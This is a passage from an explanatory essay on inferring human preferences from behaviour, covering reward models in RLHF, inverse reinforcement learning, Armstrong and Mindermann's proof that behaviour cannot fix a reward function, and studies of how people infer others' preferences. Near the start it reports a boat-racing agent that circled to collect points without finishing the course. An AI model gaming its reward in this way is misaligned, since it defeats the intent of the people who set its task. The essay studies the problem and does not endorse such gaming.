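# Checking learned models of human preferences against human judgement

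## What is learned, and what it could be checked against

A learned model of human preferences is a function that scores outcomes by how much people seem to want them. A program estimates this function from evidence about those people. Social networks use such models to pick the posts a user sees. Roboticists use them to teach robots tasks without writing out every rule, and AI developers use them to train language models to give answers that people like.

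Engineers infer the score from what people do because writing it by hand tends to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise its score never finished the course, because crashing round in circles earned more points. An inferred score might avoid that sort of failure. It might also be wrong, and the error would be harder to spot than the boat's, since nobody has a correct score for a human being to compare it with.

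### From behaviour to a reward function

The methods differ a good deal in detail, but each takes data about people, applies an assumption about how people choose, and produces a reward function.

The data can be almost anything a person does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, list the kinds that robotics researchers had tried: someone demonstrates the task, compares two attempts by the robot, pushes its arm aside, describes the goal in words, or hits the off switch. Even a row of shoes by the front door is evidence, because somebody made the effort to line them up. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, even when nobody stated the options. A person who switches a robot off could have let it run, so the program should conclude that what the robot was about to do had a low reward.

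The assumption about choosing usually takes this form:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that option $c$ leads to, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. In between, she makes mistakes, but less often when they would lose more reward. The best option is always her most likely choice, an assumption that matters a great deal.

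A program can use the formula to infer a reward function from the choices people made. It starts with many candidate functions, computes how probable each one makes those choices, and gives more weight to the candidates that make them more probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish policies, reward functions and planners. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function scores situations and actions by how much the agent values them, and formally represents the agent's preferences. A planner is the process, rational or biased, that turns a reward function into a policy. In symbols, $p(R) = \pi$, where $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the policy. The planner includes everything that affects a person's behaviour but isn't part of what she wants, such as foresight, forgetfulness or weakness of will. A planner-reward pair is one way to explain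 a policy, as the result of that planner acting on that reward function.

Regret measures how much a mistake costs. It is the value lost by following one policy instead of the best one, measured by a given reward function:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

$V_R^{*}$ is the expected total reward of the best policy, and $V_R^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. Suppose a reward function gives one point for each day without a cigarette and nothing for a day with one. Over a year, the best policy collects 365 points and a daily smoker collects none, so her regret is 365. If the reward function gave the point for smoking instead, her regret for the same year would be zero. Low regret is therefore a good sign only if the reward function is the right one.

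Inverse reinforcement learning is the oldest of these methods to have its own name in AI. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and uses trial and error to find a policy that earns a lot of reward, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons to look for the reward function rather than just copy the behaviour, which would be easier: a copy cannot do better than the human it imitates, may not carry over to new surroundings, and gives an engineer little to inspect. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act optimally, or optimally with some random noise, as in the formula above.

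### Reward models for language models

Most people encounter learned preferences today through chatbots, usually without knowing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a single score, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning (imitation of good answers) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. RLHF mainly affects the model's style and how well it matches tastes that are hard to define.

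The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the earlier formula with two options and $\beta = 1$. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three gives about 95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a hundred points to every answer changes no prediction. Training adjusts the network to make the judgements people made as probable as possible, which for a single comparison means making $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the result as an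 absolute measurement.

Lambert notes that reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning pose the same problem at a high level, although researchers mostly treat them as separate fields. Both also lack an observed reward to check the learned one against. The formula assumes that a true reward lies behind the comparisons, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, nobody observes it. The developer has only labels, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says these come from people working to instructions, under time pressure and within a particular culture, who may reward a confident answer that is false. When many people supply the labels, the *Survey* adds, the fitted score also depends on whom the developer sampled and on how the training procedure combines their disagreements.

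None of this would matter much for a sum in arithmetic, because it has a correct answer to check against. Lambert's example is a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two chatbots. There is no answer key for which poem is better, so if a reward model scores one higher, the only check on that score is further human judgement.

### The smoker who wishes to quit

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets her smoking. They point out that a model could predict her behaviour very well and still fail to identify what she values.

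Suppose a smoker who wants to quit accepts 19 of every 20 cigarettes that friends offer her. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that record scores smoking about 2.9 points (the natural logarithm of 19) above abstaining. It correctly predicts that she will accept 95 per cent of the time, but if we take her wish to quit at face value, it ranks the two options backwards. This happens because the model assumes that people are always most likely to choose the option they value most. More data showing the same behaviour would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

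This fault is usually called misspecification, a mismatch between how people choose and how the learning procedure assumes they choose. Evans and colleagues respond by using a model of decision-making that allows for false beliefs and temptation. They infer a person's preferences and beliefs by running this model backwards from observed choices, a method called inverse planning. They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff $d$ steps in the future counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, and a larger $k$ means a more impatient person.

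Suppose, using invented numbers, that $k = 1$ and that a cigarette gives the smoker 10 points of pleasure at once and 30 points of harm nine days later. Tonight she discounts the harm to 30/10 = 3, which is less than the 10 points of pleasure, so she smokes. But when she thinks about the same cigarette a month ahead, she discounts the pleasure to 10/31, about 0.3, and the harm only to 30/40, or 0.75, so she sincerely plans to refuse it. Without discounting, the cigarette is worth minus 20 to her.

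Both models predict that she will smoke tonight, but only the Bradley-Terry model represents smoking as something she wants, by including it in the reward function. The model with discounting attributes her smoking to a weakness in the planner.

### Choosing, saying, endorsing

Calling either model mistaken assumes some idea of what the smoker actually values, and people can mean different things by "actually values".

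People who speak of a person's preferences may mean what she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not gone that far, but the idea of revealed preference, meaning preference inferred from behaviour, stayed in use. It appeals in machine learning because behaviour is what a machine can record. Gabriel (2020) acknowledges this appeal in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, but also describes what choices leave out or distort. Choices carry little information about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and those who have lived with deprivation all their lives may have learned to want little.

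In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make a person's actions rational, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two often coincide, but Beshears and colleagues name five circumstances that make a gap more likely: passive choice (going along with a default), complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose good and bad effects come at different times. Smoking involves at least the last two, since the pleasure comes before the harm and cigarettes were heavily advertised for much of the last century.

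A person's preferences may also mean what she says she wants, as when a smoker says she wants to stop. Statements can cover things that choices do not, such as regrets or situations she has never been in. But Gabriel observes that a clearly expressed intention can still rest on bad information or bad reasoning, and a smoker who says she wants to quit may say so mainly because her doctor is in the room. The comparisons that train reward models are at least partly stated preferences. An annotator does choose between two answers, but she need not live with either, so her click is closer to an opinion about which answer is better than to a choice like the smoker's.

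The most demanding meaning is what the smoker would endorse on reflection. Gabriel's version is what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want models that can distinguish changes of values that someone would endorse after further thought from those produced by outside pressure or manipulation. Reflection would not necessarily lead the smoker to endorse her wish to quit. Calm and fully informed, she might decide that she enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk, and that the wish to quit was really her sister's.

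This meaning is probably the closest to what most people have in mind when they talk about someone's real values. It is also the hardest to get data on, because the reflection has usually not taken place. Gabriel concedes that an AI system built to follow informed preferences would have to put a corrective filter over the preferences it observes, and that the approach then stops being strictly empirical. Edelman and colleagues press the same point: somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice, and preference data do not settle either matter. (Gabriel also keeps a person's interests separate from all of this. Quitting may be good for the smoker even if no amount of reflection would bring her to want it.)

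The same model can therefore pass one check and fail another. The Bradley-Terry model of the smoker easily matches her choices but not what she says. Nobody can tell whether it matches what she would endorse without a way to learn what that is. Even so, developers tend to rely on choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, alongside systems that rely heavily on clicks, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still criticises developers for using preferences in place of values.

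### A proof and an everyday skill

If told only that a woman throws away a half-full packet of cigarettes every Sunday night and buys a new one every Monday morning, most people would easily guess that she wants to stop smoking and can't. They would be inferring a preference that most of her behaviour contradicts.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's reward function, since any reward function fits the person's complete policy if paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong, who at first found the result counter-intuitive, has also put the case against it. People apparently do what the theorem rules out when they watch someone and estimate what she wants. There is evidence that these estimates are good, because the person being watched often agrees with them and they help to predict what she does next.

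Both the proof and the skill are hard to dismiss. The core of the proof takes only a line or two, and friends, parents and shopkeepers rely on the skill all day. How do people manage it, and does their success provide a standard for checking a machine that attempts the same thing?

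## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what someone values

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an AI system already knows a person's complete policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and knows how the world responds to each of her actions. Watching her would teach it nothing more, because it can already predict everything she does. It only has to explain the policy by finding a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy.

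Each pair consists of a reward function and a planner. The reward function can assign any scores between −1 and 1, and the planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, even if the resulting policies are foolish.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, some planner $p$ turns $R$ into $\pi$. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$, so $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. A woman's complete behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting to smoke, wanting to quit, or having no view on the matter.

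Choosing a planner in advance doesn't automatically help, because if the planner can produce the policy at all, some reward function makes it do so. An economist who insists that a smoker is perfectly rational can always find something she is rationally pursuing.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. They also put it in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is, given a reward function, an observer has to add up the possibilities for the planner:

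$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last factor is the prior probability of each planner. The sum can't be calculated without it, and the behaviour doesn't determine it.

### Five explanations of one smoker

A hypothetical smoker abstains when she is alone at home and smokes when a friend offers her a cigarette. These are the only two situations she faces, and smoking and abstaining are her only possible actions. We assume that neither action affects which situation comes next, so we can judge each choice separately.

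A natural guess is that she would rather not smoke but finds it hard to refuse. In the matching planner-reward pair, the reward gives one point for abstaining and none for smoking in both situations. The planner selects the higher-scoring action except when a cigarette is offered, in which case it selects smoking. This is the sensible pair, meaning the one that agrees with human judgement about when she is being rational.

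Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, which reproduce the behaviour exactly but are not sensible accounts of what the agent values. The first pairs the planner from the proof, which they call indifferent, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second pairs a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives one point for the action the policy takes and zero for any other. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward function $-R_\pi$.

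The same flip works on any pair of a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that produces her behaviour $\pi$. The planner $-p$ reverses the sign of every score and then proceeds as $p$ would, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, because the two reversals cancel. The pair $(-p, -R)$ therefore fits her behaviour as well as $(p, R)$ does, although it assigns her the opposite values.

| Explanation | Alone: score for smoking, abstaining | Offered one: score for smoking, abstaining | What the planner does | Her mistakes |
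|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible pair $(p, R)$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Picks the higher score, but takes any cigarette on offer | Smoking when a friend offers |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows the policy whatever the scores | None |
| Greedy planner, $R_\pi$ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher score | None |
| Anti-greedy planner, $-R_\pi$ | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower score | Everything she does |
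| Negative of the sensible pair $(-p, -R)$ | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Picks the lower score, but takes any cigarette on offer | Abstaining at home |

All five rows predict that she abstains at home and smokes with her friend, but they explain her behaviour very differently. In one she has no preferences, in another she wants exactly what she does at every moment, and in a third she dislikes everything she does. In the bottom row, she loves smoking but can't bring herself to do it when she is alone.

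A real observer could face the choice in that row, even though it may look like a trick with minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives, and calling is rational under either one, given how she estimates Bob's cards.

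### What a wrong guess can cost

If all the compatible reward functions recommended much the same treatment of the smoker, none of this would matter. They don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret to show how far apart they can be. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved it in 2017 for a related problem, in which an AI system sees a corrupted version of its reward. Let $\pi$ now stand for the policy of an AI system that acts on the person's behalf. Then

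$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi', R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Every reward function is compatible with the human's behaviour, so the system cannot rule any of them out. Whatever the system does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible loss.

For any $R$, the best policy under $-R$ is the worst under $R$. The system's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ therefore add up to the difference in value between the best and worst policies for $R$, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that difference. Choosing the $R$ for which the difference is greatest gives the bound.

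Suppose an assistant has to decide, once, whether to hand the smoker a cigarette. Scores run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If the assistant hands it over, the worst case is a reward function that gives −1 for that and 1 for withholding it, so the regret is 2. Withholding it also has a worst-case regret of 2, under the opposite reward function. If the assistant tosses a coin, it scores 0 on average under either function when it could have scored 1, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. If the assistant knows nothing about the planner, no other strategy guarantees a lower regret than a coin toss.

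One conference reviewer thought this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper added little to what Everitt and colleagues had shown, and urged the pair to put more emphasis on their argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

Scientists have the same kind of problem with any finite set of data. Infinitely many curves pass through the same ten points, and a researcher who assumes nothing can't predict the eleventh. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations among those that fit equally well. It seems to suit this case, since the degenerate pairs look contrived.

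To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity because a short program can print "9" a million times. A million digits from rolls of a fair ten-sided die will almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits would reproduce them.

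The measure of complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, and then no pair would be simpler. An object's complexity in any two languages differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages. They list the steps that build a degenerate pair: apply a planner to a reward function, turn a policy into the planner that always returns it, turn a policy into the reward function $R_\pi$, attach a zero reward or a greedy planner, and reverse both signs. A language is reasonable if it can express these steps so briefly that converting a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, never adds more than some small number of bits, $c$. They admit that how small $c$ has to be is a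 matter of intuition, but most of the steps are trivial in an ordinary language. For example, picking the highest score takes only a loop and a comparison.

By their Proposition 7, the three degenerate pairs are then among the simplest compatible pairs. A program can run the simplest compatible pair to get the policy, then wrap that policy in an indifferent planner with zero reward. This program is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest one possible. The other two degenerate pairs need slightly different wrapping. By Proposition 8, the sensible pair and its negative also differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits, because reversing the signs turns each into the other.

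So the razor does not remove the degenerate pairs, and neither does adding a penalty for slow programs. The greedy pair seems slow, because the planner checks every possible action and $R_\pi$ has to run the whole policy for each check. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that add the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. The indifferent planner never uses its reward function and runs the policy only once, so these measures do not rule it out. The proof for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, which they only sketch, needs the extra assumption that planners can read a reward function's source code. Such a planner can detect that the code contains a policy, run it once and return the result.

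Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair keeps one of its two parts trivial. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

### What is proved and what is only argued

Propositions 7 and 8 show that the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the minimum, but the sensible pair could still be the minimum. A few bits can matter a lot, because a standard way to turn simplicity into probability halves a program's weight for every extra bit. Under that weighting, a 20-bit advantage gives odds of about a million to one.

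To close this gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that the sensible pair is not close to the simplest. They present this as Conjecture 9 and say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. A more formal argument would be hard to give because it would need a formal definition of a sensible pair. Such a definition would probably solve the whole problem, since a program could then search for pairs that met it.

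Their main argument is about how much information it takes to specify what counts as a bias. In one experiment they cite, people were willing to pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called anchoring. A sensible pair has to include how strong the effect is, in which people, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, along with the same kind of detail for every other bias. In principle, the pair determines the person's regret in every situation she could face. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because their regret is zero everywhere or, in the anti-greedy case, one point at every step. The last column of the smoker's table shows the difference on a small scale. Each degenerate pair needs only a word or phrase that holds everywhere, while the sensible pair needs a description of when she goes wrong.

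Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour. People disagree about which choices are irrational, and a person can change her mind after hearing an argument, as some subjects did in experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles. Even the order of survey questions can shift what people say about their own values. A verdict on the smoker would therefore contain information about whoever was judging her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for a few thousand years without finding one, though they offer this as a sign of difficulty, not a proof.

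Many readers nevertheless feel that "she wants to quit and can't" is a far simpler account of a smoker than a planner built from a list of all her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this feeling with Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities that feel effortless to people, such as recognising a face or getting on with colleagues, are often the hardest to program. "She can't resist" takes only three words because the listener already knows about temptation, friendship, embarrassment and nicotine, all of which a program would have to include. Stuart Armstrong (2020) adds in *Learning human preferences* that people read one another partly by projecting their own preferences and beliefs. When they judge how long an explanation of the smoker is, they leave out what their own brains contribute to it.

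This seems to explain why intuitions about simplicity are unreliable here, but it doesn't show that the conjecture is true. A complicated thing can feel simple and still be the simplest thing that does the job.

### Could the sensible pair be the simplest after all?

Critics of the conjecture agree that the sensible pair is complicated. But any program that reproduces everything a human being would do must be enormous, and perhaps none is shorter than the sensible pair. A degenerate pair contains the policy, so its program must still produce that policy. If the shortest way to do so is to store what the person wants and how she plans, and to compute her actions from these, then even the indifferent planner contains the sensible pair, plus some extra code. A search for the simplest pair would then find the sensible one first.

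They also say that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, and such explanations have degenerate versions too. One leaves the initial conditions empty and has a single law listing everything that ever happens. Another puts the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the real laws and conditions, and neither helps us work out what would have happened if something had gone differently. Physicists have also failed, so far, to find a complete theory. If such facts showed that Occam's razor can't find what people want, they would also show that it can't find the laws of nature.

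The best answer to the first objection makes the point about bias more exact. From the sensible pair, a short calculation gives both the policy and the complete list of mistakes. Call the list $B$. A program for the pair must then be about as long, at least, as the shortest program for the two together:

$$K(p, R) \;\gtrsim\; K(\pi, B)$$

Suppose we explain a person's behaviour $\pi$ by pairing a set of values with a way of acting on them, and prefer the pair with the shortest description. A degenerate pair, such as one that treats everything she does as exactly what she wants, is only slightly longer than $K(\pi)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of her behaviour. We would therefore reject the sensible pair, which allows for her mistakes, unless some short program can derive those mistakes from her behaviour, and nobody has found such a program.

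But this answer comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. If the critics are right, a short program of that kind exists. It would find the shortest program that generates her behaviour, look inside it for the planner and the reward function, and use them to identify her mistakes. Nobody can carry this out, because no general method finds shortest programs. Centuries of failure to derive people's biases from their behaviour are therefore weak evidence about whether the sensible pair is the simplest, since we would expect failure either way.

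I think the comparison with physics is weaker than it first appears. Physicists need real laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, but an observer with the smoker's complete policy already knows what she would do in every circumstance before searching for a planner. The remaining question is which part of her counts as wanting and which as error, and it has no obvious counterpart in physics.

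Proposition 8 also holds despite the objection. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its negative is at most $c$ bits longer. A preference for simplicity might also remove two cancelling minus signs from a physical theory, but the margin would depend on the programming language. In physics the choice would make no practical difference, because both versions give the same predictions. It would matter for the smoker, because a machine that maximises $-R$ would press cigarettes on her, while one that maximises $R$ would help her quit.

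Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Both sides also face another difficulty, because the shortest program for a human being may not divide into a planner and a reward function. Brains have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which of them a helpful machine should serve and which it should correct.

### The older ambiguities, and why more data can reduce them

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long known that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine the reward function. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged. These changes are harmless because they also preserve the ranking of outcomes.

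A more serious ambiguity comes from the fact that actions have consequences later. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have each found out about it. Take any function $h$ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward function to

$$r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\, P(s' \mid s, a) - h(s)$$

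where $\gamma$ is the weight of the next step relative to this one and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$. The person's behaviour stays exactly the same. To see why, let $h$ be 5 for being at a party and 0 for everything else. An action that is sure to lead to the party gains $5\gamma$ points, and whatever she does at the party loses 5. That loss comes one step later, so from today's point of view it is also worth $5\gamma$, and the two cancel. This works only while the same actions lead to the party. If the bus that used to go there now goes to the library, the bonus is attached to the wrong bus, and $r$ and $r_h$ can predict different behaviour.

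That failure is useful to the observer, who can move people to new surroundings and see which reward function still works. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to fix the reward up to an added constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a single environment, changes of the $r_h$ kind are the only ones that leave the agent's behaviour the same, if we know how the world works, how much the agent discounts the future and what sort of noise affects its choices.

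These results all assume that the observer knows how the person plans. Without that assumption, observing the person in new surroundings doesn't help. Suppose we also follow the smoker onto a train, where she abstains. The indifferent planner's list gains an entry, and $R_\pi$ awards a point for one more action. The negative of the sensible pair now includes a third situation in which she fails to smoke despite longing to. Armstrong and Mindermann had already assumed that the policy covers every situation, so there was no unseen behaviour that could have decided the matter.

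Rawat and Rust give an example similar to the greedy pair. They set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal, but it is not her true reward. Economists normally avoid this problem by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each situation, such as doing nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but the estimated rewards are wrong.

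### Recent results on the same problem

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 find versions of the problem in settings closer to the ones that AI developers work in. The clearest for reward models is by Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. He supposes that people who compare two chatbot answers don't always look carefully, so that the log-odds of their choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

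where $\Delta$ is how much better one answer really is, $\beta$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with no default and full attention everywhere. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose answer A, which gives log-odds of about 0.4. Perhaps A is better by 0.4 points and people looked properly. Perhaps it is better by 4 points, but the difference was hard to see and $\beta$ was only 0.1. Or B is better by half a point, and a default worth 0.9 hid the fact. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and default in general, and that a larger model or more labels of the same kind won't change this. He does find that response times carry some information about the size of the gap that the choices lack.

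*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deals with learning from several experts, each of whom has a trust score that can be negative if they systematically prefer the worse option. The predicted choices depend only on the product of trust and reward difference. Reversing both the reward function and the sign of every trust score therefore fits the choices exactly as well, but the model then treats honest experts as people who systematically prefer the worse option.

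In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), the unknown is what a person perceives. The paper compares two learners who repeatedly choose among options with random payoffs. One misperceives the payoffs, while the other sees them accurately in a world where the payoffs are different. Both start with the same beliefs and update them in the same way, and the paper proves that their recorded histories have the same probabilities. So someone who sees only their choices can't tell a biased person from an unbiased one in different circumstances.

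These results are narrower than the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem because each assumes a good deal about how people choose. They are more worrying in one respect, because the ambiguity remains even under realistic assumptions. Strong enough assumptions do remove it, though. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) covers competitive games in which the form of the planner is known, except for one number that measures how rational the players are. If the overall scale of the rewards is fixed, the players' behaviour determines both their rewards and that number, provided the behaviour is varied enough and isn't purely random. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Supervised Reward Inference* that an engineer must either assume a correct link from rewards to behaviour or learn one from cases where the rewards are already known.

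### What a successful prediction can show

The usual way to test a learned model is held-out prediction, which means checking it on choices not used to build it. This is a good test of whether the model has found the policy. For example, someone who had only seen the smoker at home might conclude that she never smokes, but seeing her with her friend one evening would refute this.

But the five explanations in the table would all score 100 per cent, on that evening and every other. Compatible pairs produce the same policy by definition, and a policy is all that a test of prediction examines. In Bayesian terms, two compatible pairs make any behavioural data $D$ equally probable, so the data cancel out of the comparison:

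$$\frac{P(p_1, R_1 \mid D)}{P(p_2, R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(p_1, R_1)}{P(p_2, R_2)}$$

Even a million correct predictions cannot show whether a smoker wants to quit or longs to smoke at home if both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Real data cover only some situations, so two models can also agree on the recorded data and disagree elsewhere. Testing their predictions in new situations can then help tell them apart. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this second problem, in particular which actions remain possible in a changed environment when an agent's behaviour only partly reveals its beliefs about the world. More observation can reduce that uncertainty.

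A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that existing methods work well enough in practice despite the ambiguity. This is a fair point for a robot that only has to imitate a competent driver, because it needs the driver's policy but not an explanation of it. The objection doesn't apply to a machine meant to improve on what people do, because it has to identify which parts of their behaviour to keep.

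A system that shows people manipulative adverts can infer from their purchases that they like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the buyers' behaviour fits a rational planner with a new reward function that favours the product. It also fits the old reward function with a planner that the adverts have overridden. Both pairs predict the purchases perfectly, but the adverts did harm only under the old reward function.

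Asking people what they value, or reading what they have written, does not solve the problem because, as Armstrong points out, speech is behaviour too. "I want to quit" is something the smoker says in certain situations, and the indifferent planner has an entry for it. An observer who takes her words as evidence of her wishes is assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. We would not interpret a dishonest politician's speech this way. Armstrong argues that the result still applies if we add psychology papers, Wikipedia and the policies of every living person to the evidence.

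Looking inside the agent is more promising, because two agents with the same policy can differ internally. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she calls when the cards favour her or when Bob's manner suggests that he will win. Armstrong and Mindermann use Alice to make this point, but they add that reading the code works only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. Human brains don't have labelled variables, and anyone who added labels would be making their own assumptions.

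Armstrong denies that this amounts to radical scepticism. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people's judgements of one another often agree. He and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

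## How people infer each other's preferences, and why they agree

Cognitive psychologists have tried to write out the assumptions people use to interpret one another's behaviour, and many think people do something like inverse planning, the method that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman proposed for cases like the smoker's. An observer has a rough idea of how people make decisions, and considers which preferences and beliefs would have led to the decision she just saw. This would explain why people need so little evidence. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that a single action can change an observer's estimate of what somebody thinks or wants.

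### From a choice to a preference

The observer starts with a prior, the probability she gives to each possible set of preferences before she sees anything. For each set, she works out the likelihood, the probability that someone with those preferences would make the choice she observed. She multiplies each set's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add to one. This gives her the posterior, a new set of probabilities that takes the choice into account.

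In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) work through a small example. Someone can take one of three bags, each holding one candy, X, A or B. She takes X. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 points to her, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which makes eight possible sets of preferences. The softmax rule, the usual choice formula, gives the likelihood of her choice under each set, with $\beta = 1$.

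She takes X a third of the time if all three candies are worth 1 point, and about 58 per cent of the time if X is worth 2 and the others 1. After weighting all eight cases by their priors, the observer raises the probability that X is worth 2 points to her from 0.4 to 0.56.

The observer would learn less from other choices. If there had been only one other bag, the probability would have risen to 0.51. If the chosen bag had held both X and A, and the rejected one only B, it would have risen to 0.45, since she may have wanted A or just more candy. If both bags had contained X, it would have stayed at 0.4.

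Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by giving 85 students a set of cards showing 47 such choices. They told about half the students that the coloured rectangles on the cards were candies, and the rest that they were electric shocks to different parts of the body. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X, or could tolerate shock X. For candies, the rank correlation between the average human order and the model's order was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For shocks, it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on the method used to turn the model's posterior into a ranking. Jern and colleagues had not tuned the model to the students' answers.

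They also tested versions that left out parts of the calculation. One that considered only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best did very badly, with a correlation of −0.51 for candies. If the bag containing X is the only one there, somebody who loves X will certainly take it, but so will everybody else, and the students evidently allowed for this.

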